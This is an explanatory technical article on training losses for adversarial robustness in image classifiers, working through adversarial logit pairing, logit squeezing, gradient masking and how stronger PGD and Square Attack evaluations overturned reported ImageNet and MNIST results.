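# Surrogate Losses for Adversarial Robustness: Logit Pairing, TRADES and Their Successors

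## Background: adversarial examples, attacks and training losses

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, the attacker changes each pixel of a photograph by an amount too small for a person to notice, and a network that had labelled the picture "cat" now labels it "truck". Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to such changes. The most successful method for achieving it so far is adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed images, with or without the originals. What the network learns depends on its loss, the number that training minimizes. Since 2018 researchers have proposed many losses for improving robustness, most of which combine the same few components.

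### Logits, probabilities and two ways to measure error

An image classifier takes an image $x$ and outputs one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities. Multiplying every logit by a constant above one makes the probabilities more extreme but never changes the predicted class. This causes problems for attacks, as discussed later.

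Cross-entropy measures how badly the probabilities fit the correct class $y$. It equals $-\ln p_y$, which is zero when the network gives the correct class probability one and grows without limit as that probability falls. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole distributions and needs no label:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

It is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are equal, and it is not symmetric.

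We use one small example throughout. There are three classes, the first is correct, and an attacker has perturbed the image, which changes the logits as follows.

| | Class 1 (correct) | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logits | ln 7 ≈ 1.946 | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 | 0 |
| Clean probabilities | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Perturbed logits | ln 4 ≈ 1.386 | ln 5 ≈ 1.609 | 0 |
| Perturbed probabilities | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

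On the clean image the network is right and its cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.70 = 0.357$. On the perturbed copy class 2 has overtaken class 1, so the network is wrong, and the cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.40 = 0.916$. The divergence from clean to perturbed is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{clean}\,\|\,\text{perturbed}) = 0.70\ln\tfrac{0.70}{0.40} + 0.20\ln\tfrac{0.20}{0.50} + 0.10\ln\tfrac{0.10}{0.10} = 0.392 - 0.183 + 0 = 0.208.$$

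Swapping the arguments gives 0.234. The difference is small here, but the order of the arguments is a design choice in a loss.

### The perturbation budget and the two accuracies

Without some limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a truck. The usual limit is a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the most that any pixel value may change, which is called an $\ell_\infty$ bound. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the customary budget is 8/255, which means the attacker may move each pixel value up or down by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Real attackers don't have to obey this limit, and in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the threat model highly limited. They defend its use because it is precise enough to test and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more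 realistic attacks.

Natural accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation within the budget. Sampling a few thousand cases is enough to estimate an average, but it can't rule out a harmful perturbation in a space with thousands of dimensions, so researchers have to search for one.

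### Projected gradient descent

The workhorse of that search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows which way to nudge each pixel in order to raise the loss. PGD follows it in small steps, for a chosen number of steps $K$:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the pixels.
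3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move each pixel by a step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Project: pull back any pixel that has left the budget, or the valid range of pixel values, to the nearest allowed value.
5. Go back to step 2 until $K$ steps are done.

In symbols, with $\delta$ the perturbation and $f$ the network,

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{proj}\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x+\delta^{(k)}),y\big)\Big).$$

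Suppose a pixel has the value 100 and the budget is 8, so it may range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts the pixel at 105 and the gradient is positive, a step of 2 takes it to 107. The next step would take it to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. Each step uses only the sign of the gradient because the budget limits each pixel separately, so a pixel with a tiny gradient may move as far as one with a huge gradient. PGD-20 takes 20 such steps. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of the full size $\epsilon$.

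### Standard adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this attack into a training method. They wrote robust learning as a min-max problem over the network's weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the examples the attack produces. For each batch of images, the training loop runs PGD with the weights frozen, then updates the weights on the perturbed images. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at an exact inner maximum gives a descent direction for the whole problem. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks, because their loss is not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima.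 Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this and relied on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

Their CIFAR-10 network was trained against 7-step PGD with a step size of 2 and a budget of 8. Its accuracy was 87.3% on natural test images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. The group also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. The conjecture has held up fairly well for networks trained their way, but it failed badly for later defences.

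### Why a surrogate stands in for the error count

Training aims to reduce the number of misclassified images. Gradient methods cannot use this count because it changes only in jumps as the pixels or weights vary, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Training instead minimises a differentiable surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy.

For training, the substitution has a decent justification. A misclassified image has a correct-class probability of at most one half, hence a cross-entropy of at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. The number of errors therefore never exceeds the total cross-entropy divided by $\ln 2$, and pushing worst-case cross-entropy down pushes a ceiling on the errors down with it. (The ceiling is only as good as the inner search, which may miss the true maximum.)

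This reasoning fails for the attacker, because raising an upper bound on the error does not necessarily raise the error itself. Suppose two candidate perturbations give probabilities (0.48, 0.26, 0.26) and (0.49, 0.51, 0), with the true class listed first. The cross-entropies are 0.734 and 0.713, so an attack that maximises cross-entropy prefers the first candidate, which the network classifies correctly, to the second, which it misclassifies. With $K$ classes, a cross-entropy below $\ln 2$ guarantees a correct prediction and one above $\ln K$ guarantees an error, but values in between are compatible with either. On CIFAR-10 this undecided range runs from 0.693 to 2.303, and the 0.916 in the worked example falls within the corresponding range for three classes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) criticises surrogate-based adversarial training because its design does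 not target robustness in terms of classification error, and cites evidence that surrogate-based attacks such as PGD overestimate robustness.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is a worse failure. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines it as a state in which the gradient at an image is a poor guide to where the closest adversarial examples lie. PGD then fails to find these examples even though they exist.

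The simplest cause is the scale of the logits. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\ne y} p_i \nabla_x z_i,$$

so if $p_y$ is practically one and all the other probabilities are practically zero, every term vanishes. Multiply the clean logits of the worked example by 100 and the strongest rival's probability drops to about $10^{-54}$, which is smaller than any positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent. The computed gradient is exactly zero and PGD has nothing to follow, although the rescaled network assigns every image to the same class as before and the same perturbation still fools it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 defence in nearly this condition. Its gradient was zero in almost every coordinate,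 and dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD effective again.

Gradient masking can also come from a jagged loss surface with many local maxima, or from randomness inside the defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

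A common sign of gradient masking is that a query-based attack, which uses only the network's output scores, reduces accuracy more than a gradient attack. The gradient attack should be stronger because it has strictly more information. It was stronger on a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group, where Croce and Hein measured 44.75% accuracy under a gradient attack on cross-entropy and 53.10% under a query-based attack. On the defence with the vanishing gradients, accuracy was 79.67% under the gradient attack and 47.99% under the query-based one.

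Another sign of gradient masking is that accuracy keeps dropping as the attacker adds steps or random restarts. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that nothing changes. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested a model trained to keep its logits small on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It scored 70.6% against PGD with 40 small steps and one start, but 5.0% against 200 larger steps with 10,000 restarts. The check is still routine. *MemLoss* (2025) reports only a nominal decrease from extra steps and restarts and concludes that its model is free of masking. The result does not fully support that conclusion, because every step is zero on a saturated network, so accuracy stays flat whether or not the model is robust. A flat curve is reassuring mainly when a query-based attack also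 does worse than the gradient attack.

### AutoAttack, and what an attack can prove

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings, so that the evaluation of a defence would no longer depend on how hard its inventors tried to break it.

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy with an automatic step size. It begins with steps of twice the budget and, at set checkpoints, halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if progress has stalled, then resumes from the best point so far. It takes 100 steps.
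- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same search on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, and aims in turn at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- Targeted FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class instead of the highest loss within a budget. It also tries nine targets.
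- Square Attack, from Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, uses no gradients at all. It changes a randomly placed square patch of the image, keeps the change if the correct class loses ground to its strongest rival, and repeats for up to 5,000 queries.

The DLR loss repairs the scale problem. In its untargeted form it is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{r - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

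where $r$ is the largest logit among the wrong classes, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. It is positive exactly when the network is wrong. In the worked example it rises from −0.644 on the clean image to 0.139 on the perturbed copy, and multiplying all the logits by 100 changes neither number.

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Combining attacks helps even when they are about equally strong, because they often succeed on different images. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published papers and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, with a drop of more than ten percentage points for 13 models. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark.

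AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A successful perturbation proves that an image is not robust, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is, because a better search might have succeeded. The true robust accuracy may therefore be much lower than the accuracy measured under an attack. A lower bound requires mathematical verification, which rarely gives useful numbers on large networks. The two bounds can be close, though. For one MNIST model trained to have provable guarantees, Croce and Hein cite a verified lower bound of 93.32% and measured 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack. They present AutoAttack as a minimal test, and Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence being tested.

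### The common template

Most of the losses that followed standard adversarial training fit one pattern. Write $x'$ for the perturbed copy of $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = \underbrace{A\big(f(x)\ \text{or}\ f(x'),\,y\big)}_{\text{fits the label}} \;+\; w\,\underbrace{B\big(f(x),f(x')\big)}_{\text{pairing term}}, \qquad x' \approx \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} C(x').$$

$A$ is usually a cross-entropy on the clean image, the perturbed image or both. $B$ penalises the difference between the outputs on the clean and perturbed images, with weight $w$. $C$ is the quantity the attack maximises to make the perturbed image $x'$, and it need not match $A$ or $B$. Standard adversarial training uses cross-entropy on $x'$ for both $A$ and $C$ and has no $B$. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) compares it with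 TRADES, which uses cross-entropy on the clean image for $A$ and a KL divergence for both $B$ and $C$. In adversarial logit pairing, $B$ compares logits instead of probabilities.

In the worked example, the standard adversarial training loss is 0.916, while clean cross-entropy plus a KL term of weight one gives 0.357 + 0.208 = 0.565. The KL term does not depend on the label, so it is zero whenever the network gives the same probabilities on the clean and adversarial images, even if its answer is wrong. It is zero everywhere for a network that ignores its input, and only the cross-entropy term penalizes such a network. The weight $w$ on the KL term therefore controls how much natural accuracy training gives up for more stable outputs.

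## Adversarial logit pairing and its ImageNet result

In early 2018 it was unclear whether standard adversarial training would work on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes and a far harder problem than MNIST or CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) had trained an ImageNet classifier on adversarial examples made with a single gradient step. At a budget of 16/255, the classifier kept 73.9% accuracy against a single-step attack but only 1.5% against a multi-step one. They also tried training on multi-step examples and found no benefit.

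In March 2018, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow reported in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under multi-step attacks. They attributed most of the gain to a pairing term on the logits, called adversarial logit pairing (ALP). By July, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye had reduced the accuracy of a released ALP model to 0.6% in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. The loss is still worth examining because it is the simplest version of a pairing term.

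### The mixed-batch baseline

Standard adversarial training fits the network to perturbed images only. Kannan and colleagues got better results by adding the clean images back:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)\Big].$$

They called this mixed-minibatch PGD, or M-PGD, and used it to keep accuracy on clean images high. The method came from the 2016 ImageNet work, in which Kurakin and colleagues replaced half of each 32-image batch with adversarial copies and lost less than one point of clean accuracy. In the worked example, the M-PGD loss is 0.357 + 0.916 = 1.273. M-PGD has no pairing term, so it is the right baseline for measuring what pairing adds.

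### Adversarial logit pairing

ALP adds one term to that baseline. For a batch of $m$ images $x^{(i)}$ with perturbed copies $\tilde x^{(i)}$, the loss is

$$J + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|f(x^{(i)})-f(\tilde x^{(i)})\big\|_2^2,$$

where $J$ is the M-PGD loss on the batch, $f$ returns the logits and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pairing. A training step runs PGD on the cross-entropy to make the perturbed copies, computes the logits of both versions, adds the squared distance between them to the two cross-entropies, and updates the weights. Later papers also test a variant whose $J$ contains only the clean cross-entropy. There the perturbed image affects training through the pairing term alone.

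The extra term is meant to supply information that adversarial training leaves out. Suppose an attacker perturbs a picture of a cat until the network classifies it as a dog. Adversarial training trains the network to label the perturbed picture a cat, but doesn't train it to recognize that the picture resembles the original more than it resembles other cats in the dataset. Kannan and colleagues hypothesized that adding this information through pairing would push the network to compute its logits from meaningful features, such as the position of the ears, and to ignore whatever the perturbation had introduced. They ran no experiment to separate this explanation from others.

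Before ALP, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) had already pulled the outputs for clean and adversarial images closer together, and Mosbach and colleagues point to a similar penalty from the same year in work on domain shift. ALP was new in its combination with PGD training and in its scale.

In the worked example the logits differ by 0.560 for class 1, by −0.916 for class 2 and by 0 for class 3. The penalty is

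$$0.560^2 + (-0.916)^2 + 0^2 = 0.313 + 0.840 = 1.153.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the whole ALP loss is 1.273 + 1.153 = 2.426.

Now halve every logit, clean and perturbed. Each difference halves, so the penalty falls to a quarter, 0.288. The network's answers stay the same: it still gets the clean image right and the perturbed one wrong. The two cross-entropies rise, from 1.273 to 1.611 in total, because the probabilities are flatter, but the full loss still drops from 2.426 to 1.899. A network can therefore lower the ALP loss by shrinking its logits, without correcting a single prediction. The cross-entropy limits how far this can go. (The KL divergence shrinks too, from 0.208 to about 0.052, so a KL penalty does not escape the problem.)

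Unlike the ALP penalty, KL divergence does not change when one set of logits shifts by a constant. Adding 1 to all three perturbed logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the KL divergence stays at 0.208, while the ALP penalty rises from 1.153 to 4.866. ALP therefore also penalizes any difference between the average logits of the clean and perturbed images. That difference accounts for only 0.042 of the original 1.153, since the two averages, 0.880 and 0.999, were close.

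Kannan and colleagues knew about this property and suspected that it helped. They had compared ALP with virtual adversarial training, a method from semi-supervised learning that penalises the KL divergence between predictions on clean and perturbed inputs. On MNIST, virtual adversarial training improved on adversarial training, but ALP did better than both across several settings, including when they swapped the arguments of the KL divergence. They guessed that this was because the gradients of the KL divergence can vanish when the probabilities saturate, or because matching the average logits might affect training even though it doesn't change the probabilities. Neither guess was tested. MNIST results are also weak evidence for choosing logits over probabilities, since TRADES, which uses a KL term, later outperformed ALP, according to *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial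 Robustness* (2020).

### Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing

To find out how much of ALP's effect came from the penalty itself, Kannan and colleagues also paired images that had nothing to do with each other. Clean logit pairing (CLP) uses no adversarial examples at all. It splits a batch of ordinary images in half and pairs each image in one half with an arbitrary image in the other:

$$J^{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}\big\|f(x^{(i)})-f(x^{(i+m/2)})\big\|_2^2.$$

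Most such pairs come from different classes, so the penalty pushes the network to give similar outputs for a cat and a truck while the cross-entropy pushes it to tell them apart. Suppose the clean image from the worked example is paired with an image of class 3 whose logits are (0, 0.693, 1.946). The squared distance between their logits is 7.573, and halving all the logits reduces it to 1.893. Shrinking the logits is the obvious way to satisfy both terms. In general, the expected squared distance between the logits of two independently drawn images is twice the variance of the logits, so CLP amounts to a penalty on the spread of the logits around their mean.

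The authors had expected a control condition and were surprised to find high PGD accuracy on MNIST and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They hypothesised that CLP worked by keeping logits small and so discouraging overconfidence. Logit squeezing tests the hypothesis by dropping the pairs and penalising the size of the logits directly:

$$J^{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|f(x^{(i)})\big\|.$$

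The paper describes this term only in words, as a penalty on the norm, and doesn't specify whether the norm is squared. On MNIST, squeezing did slightly better than CLP, reaching 86.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 93.2% for M-PGD. On SVHN, CLP reached 39.1%, compared with 44.4% for M-PGD. The best results with either method also required adding Gaussian noise to the training images, and noise alone raised accuracy under PGD on MNIST to about 25%.

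CLP and logit squeezing were attractive because they add almost nothing to training time, whereas training against a $k$-step attack takes roughly $k$ times as long as ordinary training. A defence this fast that came within a few points of adversarial training would have been very useful in practice. But small logits are known to make PGD overestimate robustness, and the 5.0% that Mosbach and colleagues measured on a squeezed MNIST network suggests that most of the apparent robustness came from this effect.

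### The ImageNet experiment

Most of the work in the ImageNet experiment went into making PGD training computationally feasible. Kannan and colleagues trained InceptionV3, a standard image network, on 53 machines with one GPU each. Fifty machines contributed gradients to every update, and three were spares. Each machine handled 32 images, for an effective batch size of 1,600. The updates were synchronous because asynchronous ones converged poorly. Training took about six days.

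For the white-box test, in which the attacker knows the network's weights, "Adversarial Logit Pairing" used eight attacks from earlier papers, four of them multi-step. All eight were targeted, meaning the attacker tries to make the network output one particular wrong class, either a random one or the one to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The attacks used budgets of up to 16/255, step sizes of up to 2/255 and up to 10 steps. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the right class is among the network's five highest scores.

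| Training method | White-box top-1 | White-box top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 1.3% | 6.5% |
| Single-step adversarial training (2016) | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| M-PGD | 3.9% | 10.3% |
| ALP | 27.9% | 55.4% |

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* described the result as a 20-fold improvement on the previous state of the art, but that comparison is loose. The figures for ordinary and single-step training are identical, in both columns, to those Kurakin and colleagues published in 2016, and their attack took 20 steps at this budget, whereas ALP faced 10. The comparison with M-PGD is more informative, and fairer because both networks faced the same suite of attacks. Pairing raised accuracy from 3.9% to 27.9%.

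Accuracy on clean images fell to 72%, which the paper called a slight drop. The undefended InceptionV3 of 2016 had scored 78.4%, about six points higher. A larger network, ResNet-101, reached 30.2% under white-box attack when trained with ALP. On the same architecture, label smoothing, which trains toward softened labels, reached 1.6%, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, reached 0.1%. The paper does not say whether the label smoothing and mixup networks were also trained on adversarial examples, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pairing.

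### The black-box result

In the paper's black-box setting, the attacker knows nothing about the network and cannot query it, so they must craft adversarial examples on another network and hope they transfer. The leading defence was ensemble adversarial training (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, 2017), which adds adversarial examples made on other, fixed networks to the training data. Their InceptionV3 had a worst-case error of 33.4% against transferred attacks, or 66.6% accuracy.

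Kannan and colleagues used a multi-step attack with random targets to craft examples on an ALP-trained network. These examples cut the accuracy of the ensemble-trained network from 66.6% to 47.1%. ALP scored 46.7% in the black-box test, roughly the same as ensemble training, and M-PGD scored 36.5%. Kannan and colleagues suspected that the attack was strong because the network it was crafted on had trained on multi-step examples.

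A better attack could lower ALP's 46.7% accuracy, but the perturbations that reduced the accuracy of ensemble adversarial training still work against it, even though the network that produced them turned out to be fragile.

### MNIST and SVHN

On the smaller datasets ALP gained much less.

| Dataset | Method | White-box | Black-box | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | M-PGD | 93.2% | 96.0% | 98.5% |
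| MNIST | ALP | 96.4% | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| SVHN | M-PGD | 44.4% | 55.4% | 96.9% |
| SVHN | ALP | 46.9% | 56.2% | 96.2% |

The MNIST attack used a budget of 76.5/255 with 40 steps and one random start, and the SVHN attack used a budget of 12/255 with 10 steps. Varying the pairing weight between 0.2 and 1 made little difference on MNIST, while on SVHN weights above 2 gave no advantage over plain adversarial training.

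Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) improved accuracy under attack on MNIST by 3.2 points, a gain small enough that a stronger attack could erase it. The ALP paper reports results only for an attack with 40 steps and a single start. Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% on their own MNIST network with those settings, but 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts, a drop of 3.9 points.

### How hard the test was

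Some choices that look odd now, mainly the use of targeted attacks on ImageNet, followed advice at the time. A month earlier, Athalye and colleagues had called targeted attacks the more meaningful metric because ImageNet has many near-identical classes, so an untargeted attack may only cause a German shepherd to be classified as a Doberman. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) had made the same point about breeds of sled dog. Targeted attacks were also not obviously easier to withstand. In the 2016 experiments, a multi-step attack toward the least likely class left an undefended network with 0.7% accuracy, while an untargeted multi-step attack left it with 25.9%.

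Engstrom and colleagues objected that the advice concerned attacks and does not carry over to defences. Forcing a model to output a chosen label is harder than causing any error, so targeted success is strong evidence that an attack works. For the same reason, resisting targeted attacks is weaker evidence for a defence than resisting untargeted ones. ALP's ImageNet training also used targeted attacks. Its inner search lowered the loss on a wrong class instead of raising it on the right one, which departs from the min-max problem that adversarial training is supposed to approximate.

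The 10-step limit is harder to justify. Athalye and colleagues, in the paper that supplied the advice on targets, also wrote that restricting an attacker to fewer than several thousand iterations makes no sense. Using the same 10 steps on M-PGD and ALP does not make the comparison reliable, because a loss term can change how many steps an attack needs. The ALP paper reports no ImageNet run with more steps to show that accuracy had levelled off, and no attack designed to account for the pairing term.

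Athalye and colleagues also listed checks for masked gradients. ALP passed one of them, since white-box attacks did more damage than black-box attacks on all three datasets. However, the black-box attacks were transfer attacks, not the query-based kind that best exposes masking. Kannan and colleagues did not report the results of raising the budget until the attack succeeded on every image, or of sampling 100,000 or more random points around an image for errors that PGD missed. They did warn that they had no proof that the network's true robustness was close to what they had measured, and that future attacks might succeed against it.

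## What stronger attacks showed about logit pairing

The 27.9% ImageNet accuracy reported for ALP was measured against attacks of at most 10 steps. In July 2018, Engstrom and colleagues attacked a network released with the ALP code. They raised the number of PGD steps in the released evaluation script from the default of 20 to 100, changing nothing else, and accuracy dropped sharply. They then wrote their own standard PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps.

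The attack used the original budget of 16/255 and a random wrong class as its target. It made the network predict that class on 98.6% of images, and the network classified only 0.6% correctly. Under an untargeted attack, its accuracy was 0.1%. An undefended network also scores roughly zero at this budget, so pairing had made the published network almost no more robust.

### The unreleased networks

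Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence, but said the figures in their paper came from different networks, which they had not released. They were still investigating those networks at the time of the July report. According to the code page for the attack, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, the released network was a ResNet-v2-50 for 64×64-pixel images, whereas the paper's results came from an InceptionV3 and a ResNet-101. The 0.6% therefore doesn't directly refute the 27.9%. But outsiders could not run a longer attack on the network that produced the 27.9%, so that figure remains an upper bound from a weak attack.

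In December 2018, Xie, Wu and colleagues still used ALP's 27.9% as the previous state of the art in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. But *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) describes ALP as bypassed and of unclear value as a defence.

The experiments by Xie and colleagues also cast doubt on the baseline in the ALP comparison, the 3.9% for mixed-batch adversarial training (M-PGD). They trained a ResNet-101 with no pairing term, using only targeted adversarial images from 30-step PGD, on 128 GPUs. It kept 49.7% accuracy under 10-step PGD at 16/255. They warn that the two systems differ in architecture and implementation, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of pairing. It does suggest that the M-PGD run understated what adversarial training can do on ImageNet, and that much of ALP's 24-point gain came from its weak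 baseline. Ten-step PGD also overstates the robustness of a network with no pairing term. The group's best network, which added layers that filter noise out of its internal features, fell from 55.7% under 10 steps to 42.6% under 2,000.

### How a pairing penalty can fall while the boundary stays put

Engstrom and colleagues investigated why 10 or 20 steps had been too few. They plotted the loss on a plane around individual test images, with one axis along the sign of the gradient and the other along a random vector of +1s and −1s. For some images, the ALP network had lower loss close to the image and a bumpier loss surface than an undefended network. They also tracked the loss during PGD attacks, which succeeded on both networks but generally needed more steps on the ALP network.

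A bumpy loss surface can lower the pairing penalty because training computes the penalty at only one perturbed point per image, where the training attack stopped. If the logits barely change at that point, the penalty is small, however the network behaves elsewhere within the perturbation budget.

Take an image with one pixel, a budget of 8 and two classes. Let $m$ be the logit of the correct class minus the other logit, and let the two logits be $m/2$ and $-m/2$. The network is wrong whenever $m$ is negative. Now compare two networks as the pixel changes by $\delta$:

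- In the smooth network, $m = 2 - \delta/2$. PGD climbs to $\delta = 8$, where $m = -2$. Each logit has moved by 2, so the ALP penalty is $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$.
- The bumpy network has the same $m$ at $\delta = 0$ and at every $\delta$ from 4 to 8. In between, $m$ falls to 1.8 at $\delta = 1$, rises to 2.2 at $\delta = 3$ and only then drops. Below 1 it falls steadily toward 1.8, so PGD with small steps stops near $\delta = 1$ from any start below 3. Each logit has moved by 0.1 there, and the penalty is 0.02.

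Both networks misclassify the image for every change above 4. The decision boundary is in the same place, but the penalty is 400 times smaller in the bumpy network.

Attacking with a larger step or more random starts would expose the bumpy network. A step of 4 from the clean image jumps over the hump, and the next step reaches 8. Random starts succeed if they land above 3, which 5 in 16 do in this example, but a real image has thousands of pixels. If success required ten such pixels to start on the far side of their humps at once, only about one start in 113,000 would work.

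Standard adversarial training has the same weakness, because it computes its loss only where the attack stopped. In the example, the cross-entropy is 2.127 for the smooth network and 0.153 for the bumpy one. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a network only with the attack used to train it. A pairing term also rewards this distortion, and TRADES, which has such a term, is open to the same problem. The plots are consistent with ALP training having found this kind of solution, but they don't prove it.

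### Larger steps and more restarts

Mosbach and colleagues ran a broader study later in 2018, covering all three methods from the ALP paper on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. No networks trained with clean logit pairing or logit squeezing had been released with that paper, so the group trained its own, adding Gaussian noise to the training images as in the original. They tested each network on 1,000 random test images, with budgets of 76.5/255 on MNIST and 16/255 on the other two datasets. They first searched a grid of step sizes and step counts for the most damaging PGD settings, then restarted the attack from many random points and counted an image as robust only if every restart failed.

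The three columns below give MNIST results for attacks that take 40 steps of size 2.55 from one start (the usual settings), 200 steps of size 50 from one start, and 200 steps of size 50 from 10,000 starts.

| MNIST training method | Customary PGD | Larger and more steps | Plus 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
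| Mixed-batch adversarial training | 95.6% | 93.1% | 88.2% |

Networks trained with clean logit pairing or logit squeezing lost a little over 30 points of accuracy under attack when the step settings were improved, and another 25 to 34 when restarts were added. The adversarially trained network lost about seven points in total. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack fell from 27.0% to 1.7% for squeezing and from 2.8% to zero for clean pairing.

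Many restarts were needed because most of them failed. For a clean-pairing network on MNIST, the group plotted the final loss of all 10,000 runs on single images and marked the value 2.303, above which the network must misclassify the image. On some images, PGD passed that value only from a good starting point. Plots of the loss around these images showed many local maxima.

A gradient-free attack may not get around the problem, because an estimated gradient can lead to the same local maxima. The group also tried SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at random nearby points. It left the squeezed MNIST network with 54.1% accuracy, far above the 5.0% under PGD with restarts.

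The strongest PGD attack took two million gradient steps per image. On their code page, *evaluating logit pairing methods*, the researchers invited others to break their networks with less computation. Andriushchenko and colleagues, including two members of the same group, did so a year later with Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. One run of at most 20,000 queries cut the accuracy of the squeezed MNIST network to 2.6% and that of the clean-pairing network to 6.1%. This matched the most exhaustive gradient attack, which is strong evidence that the two methods had been masking gradients.

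*Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, by contrast, reports that several ways of constraining logits, including logit squeezing, improve accuracy under Square Attack without adversarial training. Those tests used budgets of 0.15 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, half the budgets for which Kannan's group had proposed the methods. Keeping logits small may therefore move the decision boundary a little, enough to matter for small perturbations but not at the larger budgets.

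### What survived of adversarial logit pairing

Mosbach and colleagues also tested an ALP network that Kannan's group had pretrained on full ImageNet and released for Tiny ImageNet. It scored 31.8% under the usual 10-step attack, 10.0% under 400 steps of twice the size, and 3.6% after 100 restarts. Their own network, trained on targeted adversarial images without pairing, scored 25.5% under the usual attack and 16.3% under the strongest one, so the usual attack had ranked the two networks in the wrong order.

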